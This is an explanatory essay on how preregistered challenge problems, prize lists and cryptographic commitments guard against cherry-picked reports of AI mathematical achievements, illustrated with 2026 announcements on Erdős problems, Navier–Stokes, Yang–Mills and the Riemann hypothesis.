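# Preregistered challenge problems as a guard against cherry-picked AI achievements

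## Why a true result can mislead about what an AI system can do

A preregistered challenge problem is one that someone publishes, along with the rules for judging an answer, before anyone knows whether a given AI system can solve it. It is meant to guard against cherry-picking, which means reporting favourable results and leaving out the rest. The idea is older than AI. Mathematicians have long published lists of unsolved problems, and medical researchers register trials before running them. AI needs such problems largely because of who reports the results. Daniel Spielman, a professor at Yale, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that nearly all the papers on the use of language models come from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

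Suppose a firm announces that its system has solved an open problem in number theory, and referees confirm the proof. The firm does not mention that it gave the system a hundred open problems and that the system failed on the other ninety-nine. The announcement is true, and it supports an existence claim, which is that the system has done this at least once. But many readers will infer that the system is good at open problems. That is a loose version of a rate claim, the claim that a system succeeds on a stated share of a stated set of problems under stated conditions. A rate claim needs a denominator, the total number of problems or attempts, and only the firm knows that here it is a hundred.

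An existence claim can still be very valuable, because a proof is valid even if the system failed on ninety-nine other problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) drew attention to a public record, kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, of successes and failures on open problems such as those left by Paul Erdős. Models available that month succeeded on only one or two percent of the Erdős problems. But more than 600 of these were open, so the tools had still made an impressive number of contributions, mostly on the easier problems. Those successes can be enough for someone who wants a theorem, but someone deciding whether to spend a month's budget on the system, or whether to regulate it, needs to know the success rate.

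A true result can mislead even if no one deliberately hides failures. As Tao observed, a person or company whose tool makes no progress on a problem has little incentive to report that, and reported failures spread less widely than successes.

### Four choices that remain open after the results are in

The firm in the example chose which problem to report, which is the most familiar form of cherry-picking and the hardest to see from outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems and gave the cost of each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

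A developer can also choose which attempt to report. Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a system that fails on one run may succeed on another with nothing changed. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of the company's attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians, discloses that for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". When a person who can recognise a good proof makes the selection, the result partly reflects that person's ability. Sometimes the system itself makes the selection, by writing several answers and grading them, a method called best-of-n. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likened this to several students working separately and handing in only the best paper. Selecting the best answer this way is a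 real ability of the system, provided the developer reports the resources used for all the drafts.

A result also depends on the choice of system and setting: the model, its version, the wording of the prompt, the computing budget, and the harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, divides the work and checks the output. Tao has argued that capability should not be treated as a single quantity, since it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources a tool gets and the way its users report the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how far such choices can change a finding. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number seen beforehand pull an estimate towards it. Of 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling, some produced strong anchoring, some none,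 and some the reverse. A researcher could have published any of the three conclusions, and could even have reported agreement across three models from different companies as a check on robustness. The effect on problem-solving may well be smaller, because the experiment concerned behaviour, where there is no right answer to check. But the mechanism is the same, and readers of the published paper cannot see the discarded combinations.

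The least obvious choice is the criterion of success. "Solved" may mean that the system found a new proof, found one that was already published, or refuted the problem's literal wording. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models a sample of recent conjectures and repeatedly got answers of the third kind. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Others refuted conjectures about networks with a ring of five points or with a single point. Some answers noted that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and many of those also suggested amendments that would rescue it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that in at least some cases the amended version is what the mathematicians had meant. A developer who decides only afterwards whether such answers count can change the score substantially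 without misreporting any of them.

### The arithmetic of selection

If a system has probability p of solving each problem, independently of the others, it fails on all n problems with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and solves at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per problem and 100 problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the developer will usually have a success to announce even though the system fails on 98% of problems on average.

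The same formula applies to repeated attempts at one problem. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Leaving out the failed attempts also hides the cost of a solution. If each attempt costs $300 and one in five succeeds, a solution costs $1,500 on average.

The 67% in the second calculation assumes that the five attempts are independent, with only luck separating one from the next. If a system scores 20% because it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its best-of-five score is still 20%. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases.

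An announced success can be weak evidence of an AI system's ability if its maker chose it from many attempts. Suppose a weak system solves 2% of problems and a strong one solves 50%. Each tries a hundred problems in private, and its maker announces one success if there is any. The strong system's maker is practically certain to have a success to announce, and the weak system's maker has one 87% of the time, so an announcement raises the odds that the system is the strong one by a factor of only about 1.15. If the maker instead names one problem beforehand and runs the system once, the strong system succeeds half the time and the weak one 2% of the time, so a success raises those odds by a factor of 25. The proof may be the same in both cases, but it is stronger evidence in the second because the maker could not choose it from many attempts.

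### When a capability claim is testable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "Our system can do research mathematics" is not falsifiable as it stands, because no finite number of failures can refute a claim that something is possible. If the system solves a problem, the claim looks confirmed, but if it fails, its maker can answer that the problem was unusually hard, the prompt was poor or the budget was small, and that the next attempt may succeed.

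*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) implies a remedy by writing the general claim about AI as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense and under some supervision, will manage some research-level tasks with some rate of success. Each way of filling the blanks gives a different conjecture, and people who disagree about what AI can do are often defending different ones. In Tao's view, most of the public evidence does not settle which conjectures are true, because developers often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and the degree of contamination (the presence of a problem's answer in material the model trained on or can look up).

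Filling in the blanks turns the slogan into a claim that can fail. Suppose a developer claims that its system solves half of a class of problems, and agrees beforehand that five or fewer successes on 20 of them, drawn at random, will count against the claim. If the claim is true, the system has only about a 2% chance of scoring that low. If the developer had set the threshold after seeing five successes, it could have called the result a promising start.

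Philosophers of science use "severity" to mean how well a test could have exposed a claim as false. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical routes to preregistration* that preregistration does not make a test severe, but it lets readers judge how severe the test was. How much preregistration helps depends on what the researchers commit to. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a success is worth more when the claim is more specific.

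The same discipline applies when a developer would prefer its system to look weak. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A company that calls its model harmless because it did badly on easy tests should be able to say what score would have changed that conclusion.

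### What preregistration and open challenges each fix

Preregistration is a dated record, made before anyone knows the results, of what a team will test, how, and what will count as success. An open challenge is a test with published rules that outside teams may enter, on problems that the entrants did not choose. Preregistration guards against changing the test or the definition of success after seeing the results, while an open challenge guards against entrants picking problems that suit their systems.

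| Choice | Preregistration by a developer | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | Closed from the date of the record, but the developer does the picking | Closed to entrants; the organisers pick |
| Which attempt | Closed if the record limits the attempts and settles which one counts | Open, unless the organisers run the systems themselves |
| Which system or setting | Closed if the record names the exact version, prompt and budget | Usually open |
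| Which criterion | Closed if the record defines success | Closed if the rules include a grading scheme |

The "if" in the middle column matters because a developer can register a vague plan, or try the problem in private and register it only after seeing the result. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, asks whether the plan gave the criteria for including and excluding tasks before the developers built the test.

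A neater way to ensure that nobody has seen the results in advance is to preregister a test for models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses this approach to stop researchers from trying one model setup after another until the statistics favour them. The team ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, the configurations and the thresholds, together with a rule for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models later appeared.

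Registration also offers less protection against cherry-picking when nobody checks the registered plans. Binney and colleagues report that researchers can keep a plan private for up to four years on one popular platform and indefinitely on another, and that few if any journals require reviewers to compare the paper with the plan. A developer could register ten plans in private and reveal only the one that worked, and readers would still not know how many had failed.

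In an open challenge, the developer no longer picks the problem, but it can usually still run five systems ten times each and submit the best answer, or decide not to enter after seeing its results. OpenAI's ten proof attempts were for a challenge of this kind. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) fixed the ten problems and a date, specified no formal grading scheme, and invited anyone to experiment.

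### Sealing a text by hash or encryption

Some commitments have to stay secret for a while, because publishing an answer would spoil the test and publishing a forecast might influence the event. Cryptography lets people prove later that they had a particular text at a particular time, without showing it to anyone before then.

The usual tool is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or construct two files that share a string. The author writes the document, computes its hash and publishes only the hash. When the author later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. If the text is short enough to guess,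 such as "yes" or "no", the author must add a long random string before hashing, or a reader could hash both answers and see which one matches.

Publishing the hash of a prediction commits someone to it only if the hash function is secure. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) imagined a would-be Nostradamus who advertises the hash of many predictions in a newspaper, and they showed how such a scheme can be attacked. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) staged a version of it in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They announced that they had correctly predicted the winner and published the hash of their prediction, using an old function called MD5. The claim was a joke, because MD5 was broken. *Chosen-prefix collisions* explains that an author can prepare several documents with the same MD5 hash and later reveal whichever one suits.

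Even a sound hash carries no date, so the date has to come from a newspaper, a registry or some other place that the author cannot quietly edit. A hash also does not stop an author from publishing hashes of ten different predictions and revealing only the correct one. Anthropic (2026) runs a public ledger of hashes of software vulnerabilities that its models have found and that it cannot safely describe until someone has had time to fix them. In early November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 entries. By the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks withdrawn ones as withdrawn, so readers can count them. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

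An encrypted copy serves a similar purpose. Abouzaid and colleagues posted their own solutions in encrypted form, so no entrant could read them until the team released them on February 13, 2026. With some ciphers, a dishonest author could prepare a second key that decrypts the same file to a different text, so a careful author also publishes a hash of the original.

### The main positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how elaborate the safeguards need to be. Some think that solving an open problem is enough evidence on its own, and OpenAI regards novel frontier research as perhaps the most important way to evaluate its next models. Others rely on prize lists of problems that mathematicians named long before anyone could solve them. The organisers of CASP, a protein-prediction experiment, ask teams to predict structures that are not yet public. *First Proof Second Batch*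 (2026) describes a comparable test in mathematics, in which the organisers themselves tested and graded four systems on unpublished research problems. Another proposal, borrowed from medicine, is to register every attempt. Jenne and colleagues instead draw problems at random from a defined collection. Forecasters record their predictions in advance, then check them against what happens.

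## The view that a solved open problem speaks for itself

One argument is that cherry-picking matters far less for a proof than for most other evidence. If a company runs twenty trials of a useless drug and applies the usual 5% threshold, at least one trial will probably look like a success by chance, and a reader who learns about the others will rightly discount it. A proof's correctness, by contrast, depends only on its steps, so failures on other problems don't affect whether it is correct.

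Mathematicians have always judged a solution without asking how often the solver failed on other problems. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, nobody asked for a list of problems he had failed to solve. An open problem is also one that everyone who tried it failed to solve, so a system that solves it has done something people had not managed, whatever else it tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi wished that OpenAI had run a control group for its August 2026 results, but still concluded that what counts is being first to get a result and publish it.

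Open problems also have advantages over ordinary benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model cannot pass by memorising the answer, because the literature contains no complete solution. Research also requires abilities that benchmarks can miss. In its February 2026 report on its attempts at the First Proof problems, OpenAI listed some of these: sustaining a long chain of reasoning, choosing the right abstraction, coping with an ambiguous statement and producing an argument that survives expert scrutiny.

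Each of these arguments has a weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, reports that many of those solved by AI were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the site popularised them, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years only because few people looked at it.

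The comparison with human mathematicians also fails because of scale. One person can seriously attempt only so many major problems in a career, so readers have a rough idea of how many attempts lie behind a success. They can't assume the same limit for a company with enough computers to try thousands of problems.

### Two single results: unit distance and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent for the best arrangement would approach 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved this. The model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton,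 then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI chose the problems. It ran a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not give the collection's size or report how the model did on the rest. The announcement also omitted the price and the text of the prompt. OpenAI was much more open about the checking. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company privately asked Sawin, Tim Gowers, Daniel Litt and other outside mathematicians to verify the proof. The mathematicians also wrote a companion paper explaining it, and OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

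After OpenAI knew the proof was right, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. The resulting success rate covers only attempts at a single problem that the company already knew its models could solve. It helps estimate how much computing power a solution takes, but it doesn't show how many other Erdős problems the models could solve.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved two months later. It concerns maps that send a point (x, y, z) to three polynomials in x, y and z. The conjecture was that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which is computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. Adamczewski and Bloom record that on July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had discovered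 it.

This case fits the view about as well as any result could. A reader can check a counterexample of this kind by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The check doesn't require trusting the finder or knowing the prompt, the cost of the search or how many runs failed first. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that Terence Tao thought brute force "highly unlikely" to have located the counterexample. If the computer had simply tried an enormous number of maps until one worked, the discovery would have been a kind of cherry-picking.

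It is hard even to define which attempts belong in the denominator for the Jacobian result. Alpöge picked the problem, but other people were also trying public models on unsolved problems that summer, and thezvi judged that success was rarer among them. If a thousand people each make one attempt at a conjecture and one succeeds, the public hears about the success and not the other 999 attempts, even though no one has concealed anything. The successful person could be completely candid and the success rate would still be unknown.

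### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on August 1, 2026, covered problems whose main result had not been improved for at least a decade. Among other things, an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, proved that non-sofic groups exist (a central open question in group theory) and improved the known limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and described how it had reached each solution.

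OpenAI again chose the problems. It described the ten as "a selection" but did not say what it had selected them from. According to thezvi, Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, soon added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on any of them. Brown did not say how many it had tried. Willison complained that OpenAI had also left out the prompts, but called the rest a decent level of transparency.

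OpenAI gave roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens" that the solutions required. Tokens are the fragments of words by which companies measure and bill a model's output. The figure is a total for all ten problems, or about $200 each on average, though Willison took it to be up to $2,000 for each problem. It covers the tokens that led to solutions, which is also how Harvey (2026) read it in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. It leaves out the problems that Astra failed to solve.

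On September 2 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of about 2%. The rumour is unconfirmed, but it shows how much the number of failures could matter. If 500 is right and a failed problem cost as much as a solved one, OpenAI spent about $100,000 in all, or $10,000 per solution instead of $200. The true cost could be higher, because failed runs tend to use their whole budget while successful runs can stop early.

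The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected to the missing figure at once. In *Two critical updates re*, he agreed that solving the ten problems was very impressive but called the results "a numerator without a denominator". He asked whether the model could handle all of mathematics or only problems that suit a certain kind of search. Harvey thought the next credible test would be a set of open problems that the company commits to beforehand, with every failure counted.

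Alpöge soon gave the same ten problems to Fable, which was already on public sale. Within 24 hours Fable had solved five of them, working on its own with a generic prompt and no internet access. Its success rate on a fresh list of open problems could be far lower, because OpenAI had already filtered this list to problems that an AI system could solve cheaply. The hard part may have been identifying those problems, and Marcus wondered whether that was OpenAI's real advance.

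The episode also showed a weakness in the argument from existence, which is that a proof by one model is no evidence that another model would have failed. Many readers had taken the August results as a sign that Astra was far ahead of earlier models. Adamczewski and Bloom add the lack of comparison across models to Tao's list of what developers leave out. OpenAI could have made the comparison by giving its older model the same problems and budget.

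There is one comparison for the theorem about quantum games. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes spending a couple of years on the question in graduate school. About a month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on it, and the model did not make much progress. That favours Astra, but it is a single informal attempt, public only because Yuen happened to mention it.

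### October's count of 4,000 problems

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and this time it published a token count that included its failures. Willison quotes the company as using about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Readers could see that more than half of the tokens went to other problems.

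OpenAI's October 6 release went further by including the number of problems attempted. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results and said its unreleased model had attempted approximately 4,000 research problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that, by the company's account, almost every result came from a single AI agent and a single prompt.

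OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. As in August, the average covers only successes. If a failure took as much computing as a success, the whole exercise used about 32 hours of Pro thinking per result.

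Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. They also found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The success rate therefore depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a success | Groups of results | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
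| Any group in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solved special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any group with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is too strict a measure of what the model solved, because a proof can be correct without a Lean version, and OpenAI planned to add more Lean versions. Corrections have had little effect on the totals so far. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original conjecture. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for the statements proved in Lean.

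It is less clear that the 372 groups and the 4,000 problems are the same kind of unit. A group can hold a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, and OpenAI did not define "problem" in its announcement. One paper in the release settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other results from the release. If OpenAI counted those two as separate groups, they added to the 372 even though they may never have been on the list of 4,000. The 372 would instead be too low if several problems on the list ended up in one group.

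Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, at least one result did not come from the standard procedure, and it was the most celebrated one. They infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. In this result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.) The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Removing the result from the count leaves the rate at 9.3%, but the best-known success in the release does not show what the model can do with one prompt and three hours.

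Leech and colleagues also contrast October's rate with a much higher 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a social media post by Elliot Glazer. A success rate depends on the problems and the budget, and both may have changed. A model that solves half of the easier problems and 5% of the harder ones will score 45% on a list that is mostly easy and 9% on a list that is mostly hard, without having become any better or worse. Unless OpenAI shows that the two lists were alike, a change in the rate in either direction is not evidence of progress or decline.

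### How much a low success rate matters

Some mathematicians thought the October disclosures inadequate. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a response from Henry Wilton, who says he cares about more than a dozen of the problems. Wilton objected that OpenAI had not shared fundamental information about how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed, and called this information necessary for any serious scientific discussion of the tools. The count of 4,000 gives partial information about failures but does not explain how OpenAI selected the problems. It also does not show whether the failures were harder than the successes or concentrated in certain fields, or how many tries each problem got. A result that came from a single prompt may still have been the best of several runs. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for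 only ten of the results.

The obvious reply is that even a 6% success rate is astonishing on problems like these. Xiaolei Wu, writing in the same collection, found that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". When specialists have made no progress on a problem in decades, the baseline success rate is close to zero. Objecting that the model failed on nine out of ten such problems holds it to a standard that no mathematician could meet.

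This reply is right, provided the 4,000 problems really were of that calibre. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems and give one figure that helps to check this. The release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, and the rate on the ranked problems that OpenAI tried may have been higher. So the successes were not confined to neglected areas. But OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, as it seems to have done with the zeta function, so the 18% does not show that the standard procedure works better on important problems than on minor ones.

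### Claims that the 2026 record settles

Selection weakens a success as evidence only if the rival explanation could also have produced it. One chosen success therefore does little to distinguish a system that solves 2% of problems from one that solves 50%. It is much stronger evidence against the view, which many people used to hold, that AI systems could not solve serious open problems at all. Suppose a sceptic gives a system a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem. In 500 attempts, that system would have about a 0.05% chance of solving at least one, whereas a system that solves 2% of problems would almost certainly do so. A single announced proof therefore shifts the odds against the sceptic by a factor of about 2,000, even if the company picked it from 500 attempts.

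The existence claim is settled, and would be even if the rumour about August were true. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already called the results available by July an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, while noting that it was hard to tell how common such results were among problems of significant interest. The October release also reports a rough rate, with the model fully solving about 6% of a large set of problems under OpenAI's procedure and making publishable progress on a few percent more. Without the full list of problems, an outsider cannot reproduce that rate or break it down by field or difficulty.

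A mathematician with a new problem can reasonably start by assuming a 6% chance of success only if the problem resembles the ones OpenAI chose, and the company has not explained how it chose them. Readers also cannot use the announcements of these results to rank one company's model against another's, because no two announcements covered the same unfiltered list of problems on the same budget. A ranking requires a common test, such as the one Adamczewski and Bloom ran, which gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and the same budget for each.

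## Prize lists fixed in advance, from Hilbert to the Millennium Problems

In most of the 2026 announcements, the company that reported the successes had also chosen the problems. Respected mathematicians can take that choice away by publishing a short list of problems before anyone can solve them. Nobody can then pass off an easy problem as a hard one, because the mathematicians judged the difficulty years before the result. A list is also the simplest safeguard to run, since it needs no secret questions or cooperation from AI companies.

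Such lists are modeled on a speech David Hilbert gave to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900. Brilliant's *Millennium Prize Problems* credits Hilbert with 23 problems that occupied mathematicians for much of the following century. Some had a definite answer. The third was, in effect, whether a solid with flat faces can always be cut up and reassembled into any other such solid of equal volume. Max Dehn proved almost at once that it can't, so a place on the list did not guarantee that a problem would last. Other problems were too vague to settle. The sixth was to give physics an axiomatic foundation, and the last was to develop the calculus of variations further, which no proof could complete. If an AI system made progress on either, its maker and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether it had solved the problem.

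### The seven Clay problems and their rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, published its own list in Paris in 2000. Its scientific advisers, who included Andrew Wiles, chose seven problems, and the institute offered $1 million for each. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the list was meant to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier, stress the value of working on the deepest problems, and recognise historic achievements. The institute did not design the list to test AI.

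The institute avoided Hilbert's vagueness by giving every problem an official description. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its board adopted in September 2018, only a complete solution to the problem as described there is eligible. A paper on a closely related question doesn't count. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the web page that introduces the document, still presents it as the complete rules. The process has five steps:

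1. The solver publishes the proof in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The institute accepts no direct submissions, though it may relax the conditions on the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
2. At least two years pass, during which other mathematicians examine the proof.
3. The institute judges whether mathematicians around the world generally accept the proof. It can consider the papers and conferences that discuss the proof and the awards that recognise it.
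4. If the institute thinks the proof merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two or more of them experts in the area.
5. After the committee reports, the institute decides whether to award the prize and how to divide it. If the solution depends crucially on someone's earlier published insights, that person may get a share.

The rules also cover counterexamples. For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP (whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), an answer in either direction goes through the same process. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the full prize if it effectively resolves the question. If the problem survives after rewording or excluding a special case, the institute may instead pay a small award from other funds. The institute had thus decided in advance how to treat such counterexamples,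 a difficulty Jenne and colleagues faced when language models refuted conjectures with a one-element group.

The Clay Mathematics Institute can still reinterpret or change the rules at its sole discretion. It normally keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years and does not have to explain its decisions to solvers. This matters less for preventing cherry-picking because entrants have no such discretion. It would be a serious flaw if the institute were competing for the prize.

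### Navier–Stokes: the official problem, but not the version most people mean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description in 2000 and, to give solvers "reasonable leeway", asked for a proof of any one of four statements. A solver can prove that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, either in unbounded space (statement A) or in a space that repeats periodically (statement B). Alternatively, a solver can prove that a flow can break down in one of those settings when a smooth outside force is allowed (statements C and D).

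On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the proof, and that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs, for every positive viscosity, a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the theorem does not resolve the two statements without a force.

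OpenAI's proof matches the official problem but not what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, which according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) is the version without a force. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) carefully write that the proof addresses "a formulation" of the problem. If OpenAI had written the problem itself, readers could reasonably suspect it of adding the force to make the task easier, but Fefferman had allowed the force 26 years earlier. One can still regret that decision because it let solvers choose whichever of the four statements was easiest to prove, but anyone can read the statements and see which ones OpenAI proved.

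Mathematicians soon built on the result. Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the proof to make it more readable in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and claimed no original contribution. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20.

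The institute responded on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) records that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The institute takes no applications, so it could still evaluate the proof after publication.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

Yang–Mills theory describes the forces that act between elementary particles. To solve the official problem, one must prove both that a quantum version of the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of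 Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

Under the institute's rules, this does not solve the problem, because only a complete solution is eligible. It is still a major theorem, and without an official text of the problem, its maker might have presented it as another Millennium Problem solved. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The institute would have to examine the question of credit before awarding a prize.

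### The Riemann hypothesis: an exact match that nobody can read

Alpöge announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the stronger Navier–Stokes result. Matching this proof to the prize problem is straightforward because the hypothesis about the zeta function's zeros has one standard form. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a project that put this statement into Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Other people had in effect preregistered the criterion in a form that a computer could check, so Alpöge could not tailor the formal statement to whatever Claude had managed to prove.

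The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed within a day that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and compared it with the theorem using two independent tools. They then exported the raw proof, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere, and ran it through several proof checkers by different programmers. Two of these checkers are mathematically guaranteed to reject any invalid proof if set theory is consistent. A solver might also have cheated by altering the library the theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte.

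The proof is correct, but no one can yet follow it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The objection about certainty is weak after so many independent checks, which are more thorough than ordinary refereeing, but the one about understanding and responsibility is harder to dismiss and bears on the prize.

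The rules require "general acceptance" but do not specify whether mathematicians must understand a proof in order to accept it. The question hardly arose with proofs written by people, because referees had to follow an argument before vouching for it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, refers to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" and predicts an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". This interpretation of the rules is reasonable and fits the institute's original aims, but the institute published it two weeks after the proof appeared. Even these carefully drafted rules therefore left a gap that the institute, as judge, had to fill after seeing the result. Under the two-year rule, the institute cannot award a prize for this proof before late November 2028.

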